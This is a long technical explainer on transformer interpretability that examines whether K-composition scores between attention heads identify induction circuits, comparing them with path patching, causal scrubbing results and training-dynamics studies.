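A connection with an identity head could still belong to an induction circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspect that L4H7 is a relay. Its value weights overlap strongly with what earlier heads write, and its total on that side is also the largest in the model. If it is a relay, it could pick up a mark that a previous-token head in layer 2 or 3 had left at the same position and rewrite it where later keys can read it. The later head would then depend on L4H7, but a third head, which the pair's score does not include, would have performed the one-token shift. Later heads can also read the original mark directly from the residual stream, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, so it is unclear how much the relay contributes.

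Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads that attend to their own position have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, and suggested that these heads free up space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what is already there. A head that erased previous-token marks would have to write along the same directions as the marks. Its output would therefore overlap with the keys of an induction head about as much as the previous-token head's does, even though it would make induction harder.

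### Directions that carry little information

A high score can also come from directions that real text hardly uses. In the extreme case, two heads could share a strong direction that the earlier head never writes along when it processes real text. That is unlikely in a model trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights that do nothing useful, but milder cases seem quite possible.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that GPT-2's token vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean. On average, therefore, at least a quarter of a token vector's squared length lies along one direction that the tokens share. If a previous-token head copies this shared part, it adds roughly the same vector to every key, which changes all of a query's attention scores by roughly the same amount. Softmax output doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score, so this part of the connection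 would count towards the composition score without affecting where the later head attends.

### Competition inside the softmax

Attention depends on the size of the QK matrix, which the composition score divides out. In the version of the example with a QK matrix ten times smaller, a match adds only 0.5 to the attention score, so the head still prefers "Dursley" but only slightly.

Longer texts make this worse because every additional position takes some attention away from the match. With a thousand positions and one match, the small version gives the match 0.2% of its attention, and even the original head gives it only 12.9%. Keeping the original 96.7% would require a match to add about 10.3 to the attention score instead of 5.

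The direct comparison of tokens can also outweigh the match. Suppose the later head has learned from its training data that "Potter" often follows "Mrs", and adds 8 to the attention score for that pair. "Potter" then gets 95% of the attention and "Dursley" about 5%, so the head behaves like a plain copier on this text. Its K-composition score falls only from 0.5 to 0.39, because most of its QK matrix still reads the marks.

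Even a head that attends to the same position as an induction head may not copy the token there. The K-composition score leaves out the later head's OV matrix, so it is the same whether the head raises or lowers that token's probability. L10H7 in GPT-2 may be an example. It lowers the probability of names, and on repeated random tokens it gives 36.7% of its attention to the position an induction head would attend to.

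### Induction with a low score

Two heads can also work in two steps and still get a low score. If each has 64 equally strong directions and they share exactly one, they score 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than half the typical score of two unrelated heads. To exceed that typical score, they would need to share six directions if all the others were perpendicular. A single shared direction might not be enough to tell 50,000 tokens apart, but it could support a cruder match, such as whether the previous word was a title.

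A later head may also get its information from several earlier heads. If they all write the same mark along the same directions, each pair can still score well, because the score does not depend on the size of each head's contribution. The score falls when each earlier head supplies a different part of the mark and uses the rest of its capacity for something else. With four heads that each supply 16 of the 64 directions, every pair scores 0.063, half the score for complete overlap. With 16 heads that each supply four directions, every pair scores 0.031, below the chance level, although together the heads supply the whole mark.

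GPT-2 has many heads that could share the work in this way. L4H11 gives 98.8% of its attention to the previous token on random text, but the nine next-highest heads each give it 33% to 53%. Any of them could supply part of what an induction head reads.

The largest gap in composition scores is probably that they ignore MLP layers. Suppose a previous-token head writes a signal to the residual stream, an MLP layer maps it to other directions, and the induction head's keys read the result. The product of the two heads' matrices could be zero, even though removing the previous-token head would stop the induction head from working. MLPs make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues note that by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 MLP neurons per residual stream dimension have already written to the stream. The further apart two heads are, the more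 layers can change the signal between them.

### What four tests would show

The table gives the results expected from some ideal types of head on the standard tests. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.03 on prefix matching. The last two columns concern the link with a previous-token head, except where the table states otherwise.

| Later head | Copying score | Prefix matching | K-composition score | Eigenvalues of the composed QK term |
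|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copier | High | About 0.03 | Near chance | Mixed |
| Duplicate-token head | Varies | Near 0 | Near chance | Mixed |
| Duplicate-token head that matches through an identity head | Varies | Near 0 | High, with the identity head | Positive |
| Induction head | High | High | High | Positive |
| Sign-reversed induction head | High | Near 0 | High | Negative |

A duplicate-token head's copying score depends on whether the head passes on the repeated token itself or something else, such as its position. The sign-reversed head's query has the wrong sign. If its OV matrix had the wrong sign instead, the copying score would be negative and everything else would look like induction.

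In real models, a K-composition score may not distinguish induction heads from plain copiers. A plain copier could score high because it uses previous-token information for a purpose other than induction, and an induction head that works by Q-composition could score near chance.

In the table, only the row for the induction head has high prefix matching, while three rows have high K-composition. Attention on random tokens is therefore the better test of whether a head performs induction. The K-composition score is more useful for working out how a head that has passed this test finds its target.

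### The case for calculating the score anyway

The behavioural test takes very little computing. Yamagiwa and colleagues used it to measure all 144 heads of GPT-2 on 128 sequences of 200 tokens. People usually defend composition scores on the same grounds, but someone who only wants a list of likely induction heads doesn't need them.

A better defence is that the scores require no choice of inputs. Researchers can use repeated random tokens to find induction heads because they already know what these heads do, but they have no obvious text to try for a connection that nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues found their first induction heads by following up the connections in a diagram of scores, even though a bug had distorted it. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly saw that L4H7 was a hub in their diagram of projection kernels, guessed that it might attend to its own position, and then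 measured its attention.

The weights can also rule things out for every possible input, which no collection of test sentences can do. For any vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$|x^T M\, y| \le \|M\|\,|x|\,|y|$$

so if the norm of the composed matrix is small enough, the earlier head cannot affect the later head's attention much by the direct route, whatever the text. This limit uses the norm before anyone divides it by the norms of the two heads. A low composition score does not guarantee it, because two large matrices can have a low score and still have a large product. It also leaves open any route through an MLP or a third head.

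A high composition score does not guarantee that two heads work in two steps, but it helps narrow the search for pairs that do. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 by intervening on the running model would be slow, but testing only the 20 highest-scoring pairs is manageable. This approach will miss any induction circuit whose links score low.

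## How has path patching been used to check the link, and what did it find?

Path patching tests a link between two heads by changing only the signal on that link and measuring the effect. The model runs on actual text, so the result depends on things a composition score leaves out, such as where the earlier head attends and whether its output matches the later head's query. In the most detailed tests on induction heads, the link from a previous-token head to the induction heads' keys mattered, but the simple two-step account explained only about a third of what the heads did.

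### One patch on one pair of heads

The small model with the text "Mr Potter Mrs Dursley Mrs" is a convenient place to see the procedure. The researcher needs a second text, called the counterfactual, in which the earlier head should pass on something different. "Mr Potter Mr Dursley Mrs" will do, because "Dursley" now follows "Mr". The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on both texts and save the earlier head's output at "Dursley". In the original (reference) text this is the mark for "Mrs", and in the counterfactual it is the mark for "Mr".
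2. Run the reference text again. When the later head computes its key at "Dursley", swap the first mark for the second. Leave its query, its values and its other keys as they were.
3. Compare the later head's attention, or the model's loss, with the unpatched run.

Leaving layer normalisation aside, the patched key is

$$k_j' = W_K\,(x_j - o^h_j + \tilde{o}^h_j)$$

where $o^h_j$ is the earlier head's output at position $j$ on the reference text and $\tilde{o}^h_j$ is its output on the counterfactual.

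After the patch, a working induction head no longer finds a match, and its attention on "Dursley" falls from 96.7% to 16.7%, an even share of the six positions. The table shows the results of the same patch on the four altered heads that have the same K-composition score of 0.5.

| Version | Attention on "Dursley" before | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Working induction head | 96.7% | 16.7% |
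| Query rotated, so that "Mrs" looks for the mark of "Mr" | 0.7% | 49.3% |
| Query reversed in sign | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| Earlier head attends to its own position | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| QK matrix ten times smaller | 24.8% | 16.7% |

Each of the five heads responds differently to the patch. The rotated head's attention increases because its query already matched "Mr". When the earlier head attends to its own position, it writes the same output at "Dursley" in both texts, so the patch has no effect.

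Ordinary activation patching replaces the earlier head's output for every later component at once. Path patching restricts the routes by which a replacement can affect the result (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026). This matters for a previous-token head, which may feed many later heads.

### The name task in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how the smallest GPT-2 model does the name task, such as choosing "Mary" after "John and Mary went shopping, and John gave a present to". Their counterfactuals kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They measured the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56 on unpatched text.

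GPT-2 has many layers between some pairs of heads, so the procedure needs an extra run. After saving activations on both texts, Wang and colleagues ran the reference text with the sender head's output replaced. In this run, they froze every other head at its original output but let the MLPs and layer normalisation respond to the change. They saved the resulting keys (or queries or values) of the receiving heads. In a final run on the reference text, they inserted these saved vectors and let everything downstream respond normally. They averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of texts.

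Path patching with the other heads frozen blocks any route through a third head but leaves routes through MLPs open, so it can find links that a composition score misses.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. The heads that output the correct name depended on heads that suppress the repeated name, which in turn depended on four heads at the second "John". Two of those four, L5H5 and L6H9, attended to the token just after the first "John", as induction heads would.

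Wang and colleagues next tested the K-composition link by patching each earlier head's contribution to the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". Two heads stood out, L4H11 and L2H2. These are also the two heads in the model that attend most to the previous token on random text. The search did not use that information and covered up to 72 earlier heads, so the match is good evidence that the induction heads rely on previous-token heads.

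Patching the induction heads' queries at the second "John" had no significant effect. The test could have detected the Q-composition route that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, because no name repeats in the counterfactual sentences, which would have changed a duplicate-token head's output. At least on this task, the induction heads seem to work through their keys.

Knockouts roughly show how much the two previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11, matter. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified produce a logit difference of about 3.1 when every other head's output is replaced with an average. This falls to 2.28 when L2H2 is also knocked out, to 1.75 when L4H11 is knocked out instead, and to 1.31 when both are. These drops reflect everything the two heads do in the circuit, not only their effect on the induction heads' keys.

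The result is limited evidence about induction. The induction heads were patched as a group, so the experiment does not show which previous-token head feeds which induction head. In this task, the induction heads' output also mainly gives later heads the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next token. The patches therefore confirm how the heads find their target, but the evidence that they copy it comes from separate tests on random tokens. Wang and colleagues also wanted to check the key composition in the weights, but left this out for lack of time.

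Other researchers have found induction heads by the same backward search. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), which examines how a model handles syllogisms, traced the inputs of one late head to several earlier heads, then identified these as induction heads from their attention patterns. That experiment tests what induction heads send to later heads, but not where their own matching information comes from.

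### Testing a whole explanation

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalised the method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They listed all the paths that an explanation treats as important and fed counterfactual text to the rest, rather than changing one path and looking for an effect. If the explanation is complete, the output should stay the same.

A model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, illustrates what a path is. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the model computes

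$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. To test the claim that the second layer makes no use of the first, one replaces only the last $x$ with a counterfactual input $x'$:

$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x')\big)$$

The same idea works for single heads and token positions, and separately for a head's query, key and value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same counterfactual text on all the unimportant paths. With a different text on each path, components whose outputs are normally consistent would send unrelated signals, a combination that would never occur in practice.

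Exact agreement is too much to expect from a trained network, so they measured how close an explanation comes. For the induction study, the measure was the absolute change in loss at each token, averaged over the data:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } |L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{original}}|}{\text{average } |L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}|}$$

$L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss when everything that reaches the output through the induction heads comes from counterfactual text. An explanation scores 100% if it reproduces the original loss on every token, 0% if it does only as well as treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and below 0% if it does worse.

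### The 2023 induction study

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They picked L0H0 as the previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 as the induction heads, based on attention patterns. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 documents held out from training, with other documents from the same source as counterfactuals. Replacing the input to both induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, which set the zero point of the scale.

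In the simple account of induction, an induction head's query depends only on the current token's embedding, its key only on the output of the previous-token head, and its value only on the attended token's embedding. The first row of the table gives the results for these three claims, separately and together, and the other rows cover successively wider accounts.

| Account | Query | Key | Value | All together |
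|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-step account | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Other first-layer heads may contribute | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Queries and keys may also use a few preceding tokens | | | | 55.2% |
| L1H5's key may also use the attended token itself | | | | 73.5% |

With only the three basic paths intact, the loss still differed from the original by about 0.50 per token. The simple account is partly right, but it describes these two heads poorly on ordinary text.

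The second row accounts for first-layer heads that attend mostly to their own position. Such a head just transforms the current token's embedding, and an induction head can learn to read the transformed embedding along with the original. To test this for the query, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues computed the query from a spliced text that kept the current token but took every earlier token from the counterfactual. This raised the query figure by 24 percentage points and the value figure by 22.

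The figure for keys barely changed. The wider account let all eight first-layer heads carry information about the token before the attended one, but it excluded information about earlier tokens, which turned out to matter. One first-layer head, L0H6, attends to several recent tokens, so the induction heads could be matching longer sequences. Allowing queries and keys to use a window of three tokens raised their joint figure from 52.5% to 59.5%. A shorter window gave a lower figure. The corrected version of the 2021 diagram suggests the same mechanism in another model.

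### An induction head that also copies

At this point the account included every path that induction should need, but it still left 45% unexplained. To find out why, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the patched model did better or worse than the original. The patched model did worse on words such as "Newport" and "Bat" (the start of the name "Batiste") when they had already appeared in the text.

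They proposed that L1H5 has a second function, which they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them, and raises their probability. In the terms used here, L1H5 is both an induction head and a plain copying head. The attention scores from the two functions add up inside the softmax, and the same OV matrix copies whatever the head attends to.

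Parroting requires the key to carry the attended token's own identity, and the simple account excludes the route that carries it. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues restored this route for head L1H5, the proportion explained rose from 55.2% to 73.5%, the largest gain since the second row of the table.

Results on two subsets of the data support this interpretation. The first contains tokens where induction tends to help, and the second contains less common tokens that had already appeared in the text. Before the last refinement, the unexplained change in loss was 0.219 out of 0.907 on the first subset and 0.777 out of 1.444 on the second. The account therefore explained 76% of the effect on the first but only 46% on the second, where any kind of copying would be enough. These results seem to concern L1H5 alone, because the baseline for the full data is 0.432 rather than 0.702.

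This is a problem for the original purpose of composition scores. A high K-composition score between L0H0 and L1H5 would correctly suggest that L1H5 can perform induction, but it would not show that the head also does a lot of plain copying. It may be more useful to ask how much of each a head does on a given text than to ask which kind of head it is.

### Causal scrubbing of the same heads

Chan and colleagues had already run a similar series of experiments in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces their method, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be replaced with those from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour. In this case, the method is nearly the same as path patching.

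The architecture and head numbers match those of the 2023 study, so both groups probably examined the same model. The studies also share some researchers. Agreement between them therefore checks the method and the measure but is not an independent replication.

Chan and colleagues measured the loss only after tokens for which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better than the usual statistics of word pairs do. Swapping the input to the induction heads raised the average loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of this 0.053 increase each explanation avoided.

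| What the induction heads may use | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-step account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with typical attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three others left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
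| As in the third row, with a simplified version of those three heads for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| As above, with some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Their test of the key was stricter than the later one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose first test let L0H0 use any earlier token. They kept only what the previous-token head copied from the token immediately before, and took the head's attention pattern from the other text. The head therefore couldn't adapt its attention to the sentence, so the 79% is evidence that it acts as a previous-token head.

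The "three others" in the fourth row are L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, L0H2 attends from " Democratic" to all earlier occurrences of " Democratic". The outputs of first-layer heads depend only on token embeddings, with positions affecting only attention, so attending to another copy gives the same output as attending to the current token. Chan and colleagues therefore treated the three heads in the fifth row as if they always attended to their own position. The query figure hardly changed, so the induction heads seem to need only the current token's identity from them.

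The exceptions in the last row cover cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually. After a curly apostrophe, which the tokenizer splits into two meaningless pieces, the head often attends to the word before the apostrophe. In "I've", for example, it attends from "ve" to "I". Other exceptions occur after "a" and "an", and at full stops. Allowing for these cases raised the key figure from 91% to 94%.

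The two studies agree on most points. In both, the simple account does much worse as a whole than any of its parts, the query also depends on other first-layer heads, and matching uses about three tokens. They disagree most clearly about the key, where the simple account explains 53% in one study and 79% in the other, even though the stricter test gave the higher figure. The choice of tokens is a likely reason. Parroting, which needs the attended token's own identity in the key, should matter less where induction is especially useful. Chan and colleagues note that measuring the loss on all tokens lowers the percentages.

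Scherlis's earlier experiments with idealised attention patterns also pointed to matching on more than one token.

### What the percentages mean

The 53% and 79% figures do not measure the previous-token head's share of the key, because zero on both scales corresponds to swapping the induction heads' entire input, including queries and values. The key test leaves queries and values intact, so it might score above zero even if the previous-token head contributed nothing.

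Neither study reports the obvious comparison, in which the whole key comes from the counterfactual text. If that test scored 40% in the 2023 study, the previous-token head would account for only 13 of the 53 points. If it scored −20%, the head would account for 73. It would also help to know how well another first-layer head did in the same role. Wang and colleagues' search in GPT-2 does include a comparison between heads, because it patched every earlier head in turn.

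The percentages for queries, keys and values can't be added up either. In the 2023 study, the simple account misses 51% of the effect for queries, 47% for keys and 36% for values. These sum to 134%, but when the three are tested together the account misses 72%.

A high proportion explained shows that a set of paths is sufficient for the behaviour, but other paths may also be able to produce it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components whose combined output is set by majority vote. Any majority of them reproduces the output perfectly, so the test would accept an explanation that leaves out the rest. If a model had three equally good previous-token heads, an explanation that included only two of them might look complete.

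Redundancy can also make a link that matters look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main heads that output the correct name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Something similar could happen after a patch to an induction head's key. Later heads cannot change the induction head's own attention, so a small change in that attention is stronger evidence against a link than a small change in the final logits.

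### Choosing the counterfactual text

A patch can only detect information that differs between the two texts. Suppose the counterfactual for "Mr Potter Mrs Dursley Mrs" were "Potter Mr Mrs Dursley Mrs". "Dursley" still follows "Mrs", so the previous-token head writes the same mark and the patch has no effect, even on a perfect induction circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 usually completes with a larger number. When they added random noise to the number's embedding along the paths into L5H6, the probability that the model would output any number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they substituted a different number instead, it stayed at 88.0%. L6H1 behaved similarly. The two heads probably help the model recognise that a number precedes the hyphen, rather than which number it is.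 Adding noise therefore makes them look important for choosing the next number, an error that substituting a well-chosen alternative avoids.

For an induction link, the cleanest counterfactual changes only the token before the one to be copied. Wang and colleagues came fairly close by changing only the names. The two studies of the small model used unrelated documents, which change everything about the text. To score well on their tests, an explanation has to include whatever else the induction heads use besides the link, so a low score doesn't show whether the part left out has anything to do with matching.

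Results also hold only for the kind of text tested. The effects of two paths may cancel out on web pages but not on computer code, or a link that has no effect in one task may be essential in another.

### Choosing the metric

Attention is the most direct measure for a K-composition link, because the key affects only attention. However, a change in attention may not affect the prediction if the new position holds the same token. The loss reflects the effect on the prediction, but also whatever else the head does.

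The percentage of the effect explained also depends on how researchers average the loss. Suppose replacing the induction heads raises the loss by 1 on each of two tokens, and an explanation gets the first token wrong by +0.5 and the second by −0.5. The explanation accounts for 50% of the effect if researchers average the absolute differences, as in the 2023 study. It accounts for 100% if they take the difference in average loss, as in the causal-scrubbing study, because the two errors cancel.

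Such cancellation does happen with induction heads. In one of the 2023 examples, "Newport Folk" appears in the text and then "Newport" again. The original model predicts "Folk", but the actual next word is "Jazz", so the patched model does better because it is worse at induction. An average of signed differences would offset this against cases where induction helps. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' average logit difference has the same weakness.

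The denominator can also inflate the score. If the counterfactual text makes the model confidently wrong, the baseline loss is so large that even a bad explanation appears to recover nearly all of it.

### Do composition scores predict patched effects?

None of these experiments tested composition scores. Goldowsky-Dill et al. and Chan et al. picked their heads by attention pattern, and Wang et al. found theirs by patching. No published work seems to have compared composition scores with patching effects pair by pair for induction heads, so the evidence that a high score predicts a causal link is indirect.

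Yamagiwa and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they checked scores against labelled heads in GPT-2, but the labels do not measure how strongly one head affects another.

Researchers studying how a four-layer model completes argument names in Python documentation instead defined a composition score by patching. The score measures how much the later head's output changes when the earlier head's output is replaced with its output on altered text. This kind of score measures a causal effect directly, but it doesn't show whether a score computed from the weights would agree.

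*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compared the name circuit with a score computed from a model's activations on each prompt. The score divides credit for a head's attention among the earlier components that contributed to it, then traces that credit back through the model. For the keys of the four induction heads in the original circuit, a previous-token head appeared among the sources in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3 among the attention heads considered. Duplicate-token heads appeared in 10% of cases. The score also agreed well with the path-patching results for the queries and values of other heads in the circuit.

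That ranking left out the heads in GPT-2's first layer, which get high scores on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues switched to control sentences with no repeated name, components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often. First-layer components appeared about as often as before, and they seem to contribute a roughly constant amount whether or not the task is present. A composition score isn't computed from text, so it can't reveal this difference.

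The closest comparison between a weight-based score and patching involves a different kind of copying head. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied heads that copy one of the options in a multiple-choice question, and found that misleading text changes which option these heads attend to. They identified a single direction that the heads' keys read, and measured how closely the main output directions of earlier heads align with it. They also patched the output of whole attention layers at the answer options. The earlier layers where patching had a larger effect also had stronger alignment, and were generally several layers before the copying heads.

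This is encouraging, but the agreement is between layers, so two heads in the same layer could still be ranked in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues also used real prompts to find the direction that the keys read, whereas a composition score uses the whole QK matrix and no text.

A direct comparison would not be difficult, since a two-layer model with eight heads per layer has only 64 pairs of heads for K-composition. One could patch the path between each pair on repeated random tokens, rank the pairs by how much the later head's attention changes, and compare that ranking with those from the composition score and the projection kernel. The same test would show whether Yamagiwa and colleagues' two-layer model uses the link on which those two measures disagreed.

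## Do composition and induction appear together when training or architecture is changed?

During training of one small language model, the K-composition scores of the induction circuit start to rise thousands of steps before the circuit's later heads behave like induction heads. This supports a connection between composition and induction, but scores in the same model also rise between heads that do not perform induction. A small change to the architecture makes induction possible without any composition.

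### Induction without an earlier head

Olsson and colleagues built models in which a head can use the previous token's key directly. Each head $h$ in these "smeared key" models has one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and its key at position $j$ becomes

$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha^h$ into a fraction between 0 and 1. The head is ordinary when this fraction is close to 1, but as it approaches 0, the key at each position becomes almost entirely the previous token's key. The first token keeps its own key.

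In a one-layer model, leaving position information aside, the attention score from $i$ to $j$ is then

$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\; e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\; e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_{j-1}$$

The second term compares the current token with the token before the attended position, which normally requires a previous-token head. In the earlier text "Mr Potter Mrs Dursley Mrs", suppose $W_{QK}$ adds 5 when it compares a token with itself. With a fraction near 0, a single head in a one-layer model gives "Dursley" 96.7% of its attention, the same as the working two-head circuit did. With a fraction of 0.5, "Dursley" gets only 30.8%, because both positions that hold "Mrs" match as well as "Dursley" does.

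Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads drive in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

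One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models with smeared keys developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues describe the deeper models as "two-layer and larger" in the main text, but say in the appendix that they present smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

The one-layer experiment shows that behaviour alone cannot establish composition, because a smeared-key head can pass the copying and prefix-matching tests without reading any other head's output. In an ordinary transformer, we can infer from induction behaviour that an earlier head moved some information, but only because the architecture offers no other way to produce that behaviour. We still cannot tell from the behaviour which head it was, or whether its output reached the keys or the query. The experiment does not test how well composition scores work, since a one-layer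 model has no earlier head to calculate a score for.

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a related architecture that mixes neighbouring tokens' values as well as their keys to make induction easier to learn. Low composition scores would not be evidence against induction in models like these.

### The order of events in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked both attention and K-composition while training a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, give more precise timing for the K-composition scores in the same model. Together, the two papers suggest this order:

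| Training steps | Previous-token attention | K-composition in the induction circuit | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 6,500 | Rises slightly in some first-layer heads | Begins a gradual rise at about step 2,000 | Little change |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Rises in the circuit's two previous-token heads | Continues to rise | Little change |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Continues to rise | Continues, after an abrupt change of slope | Most of the rise |

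In-context learning improved mainly in the last of these periods, along with prefix matching. K-composition began to rise well before prefix matching did. Hoogland and colleagues go further and conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. That is a little too strong, because they also report a slight early rise in previous-token attention.

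The rise in composition scores is weaker evidence than its timing. Hoogland and colleagues used these scores to decide which first-layer heads belonged to the circuit, and if a pair was chosen for its high final score, that score must have risen at some point. However, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues later classified the heads by their attention in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) and identified the same two previous-token heads.

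### Why the link might form first

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this order. They analysed a simplified two-layer model with one head per layer. Its input is $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model has to produce that item's label.

The circuit can be described with three numbers, which measure the strength of the first head's attention to the previous token, the second head's matching on the first head's output, and the final copying step. If all three start at zero, no other weights can change and the inputs are perpendicular, then copying provably always emerges first, followed by matching and then previous-token attention.

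Copying can start early because even untrained attention returns an average of the context, which includes the correct label. An untrained first head also spreads its attention over everything so far, so the label after each item carries a weak signal of that item. The second head can learn to match on this signal. Once it does, training strongly pushes the first head to concentrate on the previous token. Learning to copy takes time proportional to $N$, while learning to match and learning to concentrate on the previous token take time proportional to $N^2$.

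This roughly agrees with the order in the language model, but the proof is about the strength of the link, which a composition score does not measure. In the simplified model, the strength of matching multiplies the second head's whole QK matrix, so it cancels when we divide by the norm. If items and positions have $D$ dimensions each, the K-composition score is $1/\sqrt{2D}$, the highest possible for matrices with these singular values, at any strength above zero. The score would therefore reach its final value long before the circuit worked.

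A real model starts with random weights, so the learned link has to grow relative to everything else in the matrix. Its score can therefore rise gradually, but it can also rise because the other weights shrink.

### Other causes of a rising score

A composition score can rise when weights change unevenly, but not when they all grow by the same factor. A strong direction in the later head that is unrelated to the earlier head lowers the score, so shrinking that direction raises it. If many heads lost unused weights while induction was forming, composition scores and induction could increase together without any connection between heads getting stronger.

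However, the scores in the small language model do not all change in the same direction, so a cause that affects every head alike is less likely. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied what they call multigram heads, which help predict common groups of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent. After step 8,500, K-composition rose between multigram heads in the two layers but fell between multigram heads and induction heads.

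Wang, Baker and colleagues provide some evidence that does not depend on matrix norms, by estimating how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of repeated patterns. This measure also started to change at around step 2,000, and began changing rapidly sometime before step 10,000. It describes single heads, so it cannot show which pairs were connected.

The multigram heads also show that a rise in K-composition is not specific to induction. Their scores rose in the same period as prefix matching, but pointed to a real connection that was not an induction circuit. One second-layer multigram head specialises in matching brackets. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used path patching to replace its input from the first-layer multigram heads with average values. This replacement began to increase the loss on nested brackets at about the time in training when they expected the connection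 to form. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

Even the connection inside the induction circuit may have first formed because it helped predict common sequences, and induction may have taken it over later. At step 8,500, the heads that later became the previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams, although their K-composition had been rising for more than 6,000 steps. Knowing the previous token helps predict common sequences even without matching it against the current token.

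Researchers could test for a common cause more directly by changing when induction heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when they form, regardless of model size. They also found that how often and how reliably token pairs repeat strongly affects whether the heads form. If K-composition shifted along with prefix matching in such experiments, coincidental timing would be a less plausible explanation.

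In larger models, researchers would also have to decide which heads to track, because the heads that perform induction can change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that three models in the one-billion-parameter class each reached their final number of induction heads, between three and six, within the first 6 to 25 billion training tokens, but which heads performed induction kept changing after that. Measuring K-composition only for the heads that perform induction at the end of training would miss it in heads that performed induction earlier.

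### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that measurements taken during ordinary training are only correlational, even when each one involves an intervention on a saved copy of the model. A quantity such as a composition score may grow alongside a behaviour without influencing how the model learns it. Singh and colleagues therefore "clamped" parts of the circuit, holding them in their finished form from the start of training, and watched the rest develop.

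Their two-layer model saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to look up the right one. Its accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, as it was guessing between the two labels, and then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues repeated the training with different parts clamped, using a single second-layer head:

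| Clamped from the start | How the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | A plateau and a sudden improvement, much as before |
| The first layer's whole contribution to matching | A sharper improvement, over about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 |
| Copying | A short plateau, then an improvement over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Fairly smoothly |
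| All the steps needed for matching | Smoothly |

They concluded that the sudden improvement comes from three interdependent parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. Using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching, and using more labels slowed the learning of copying. Induction can therefore appear late because copying is hard to learn, and a K-composition score would not reveal this.

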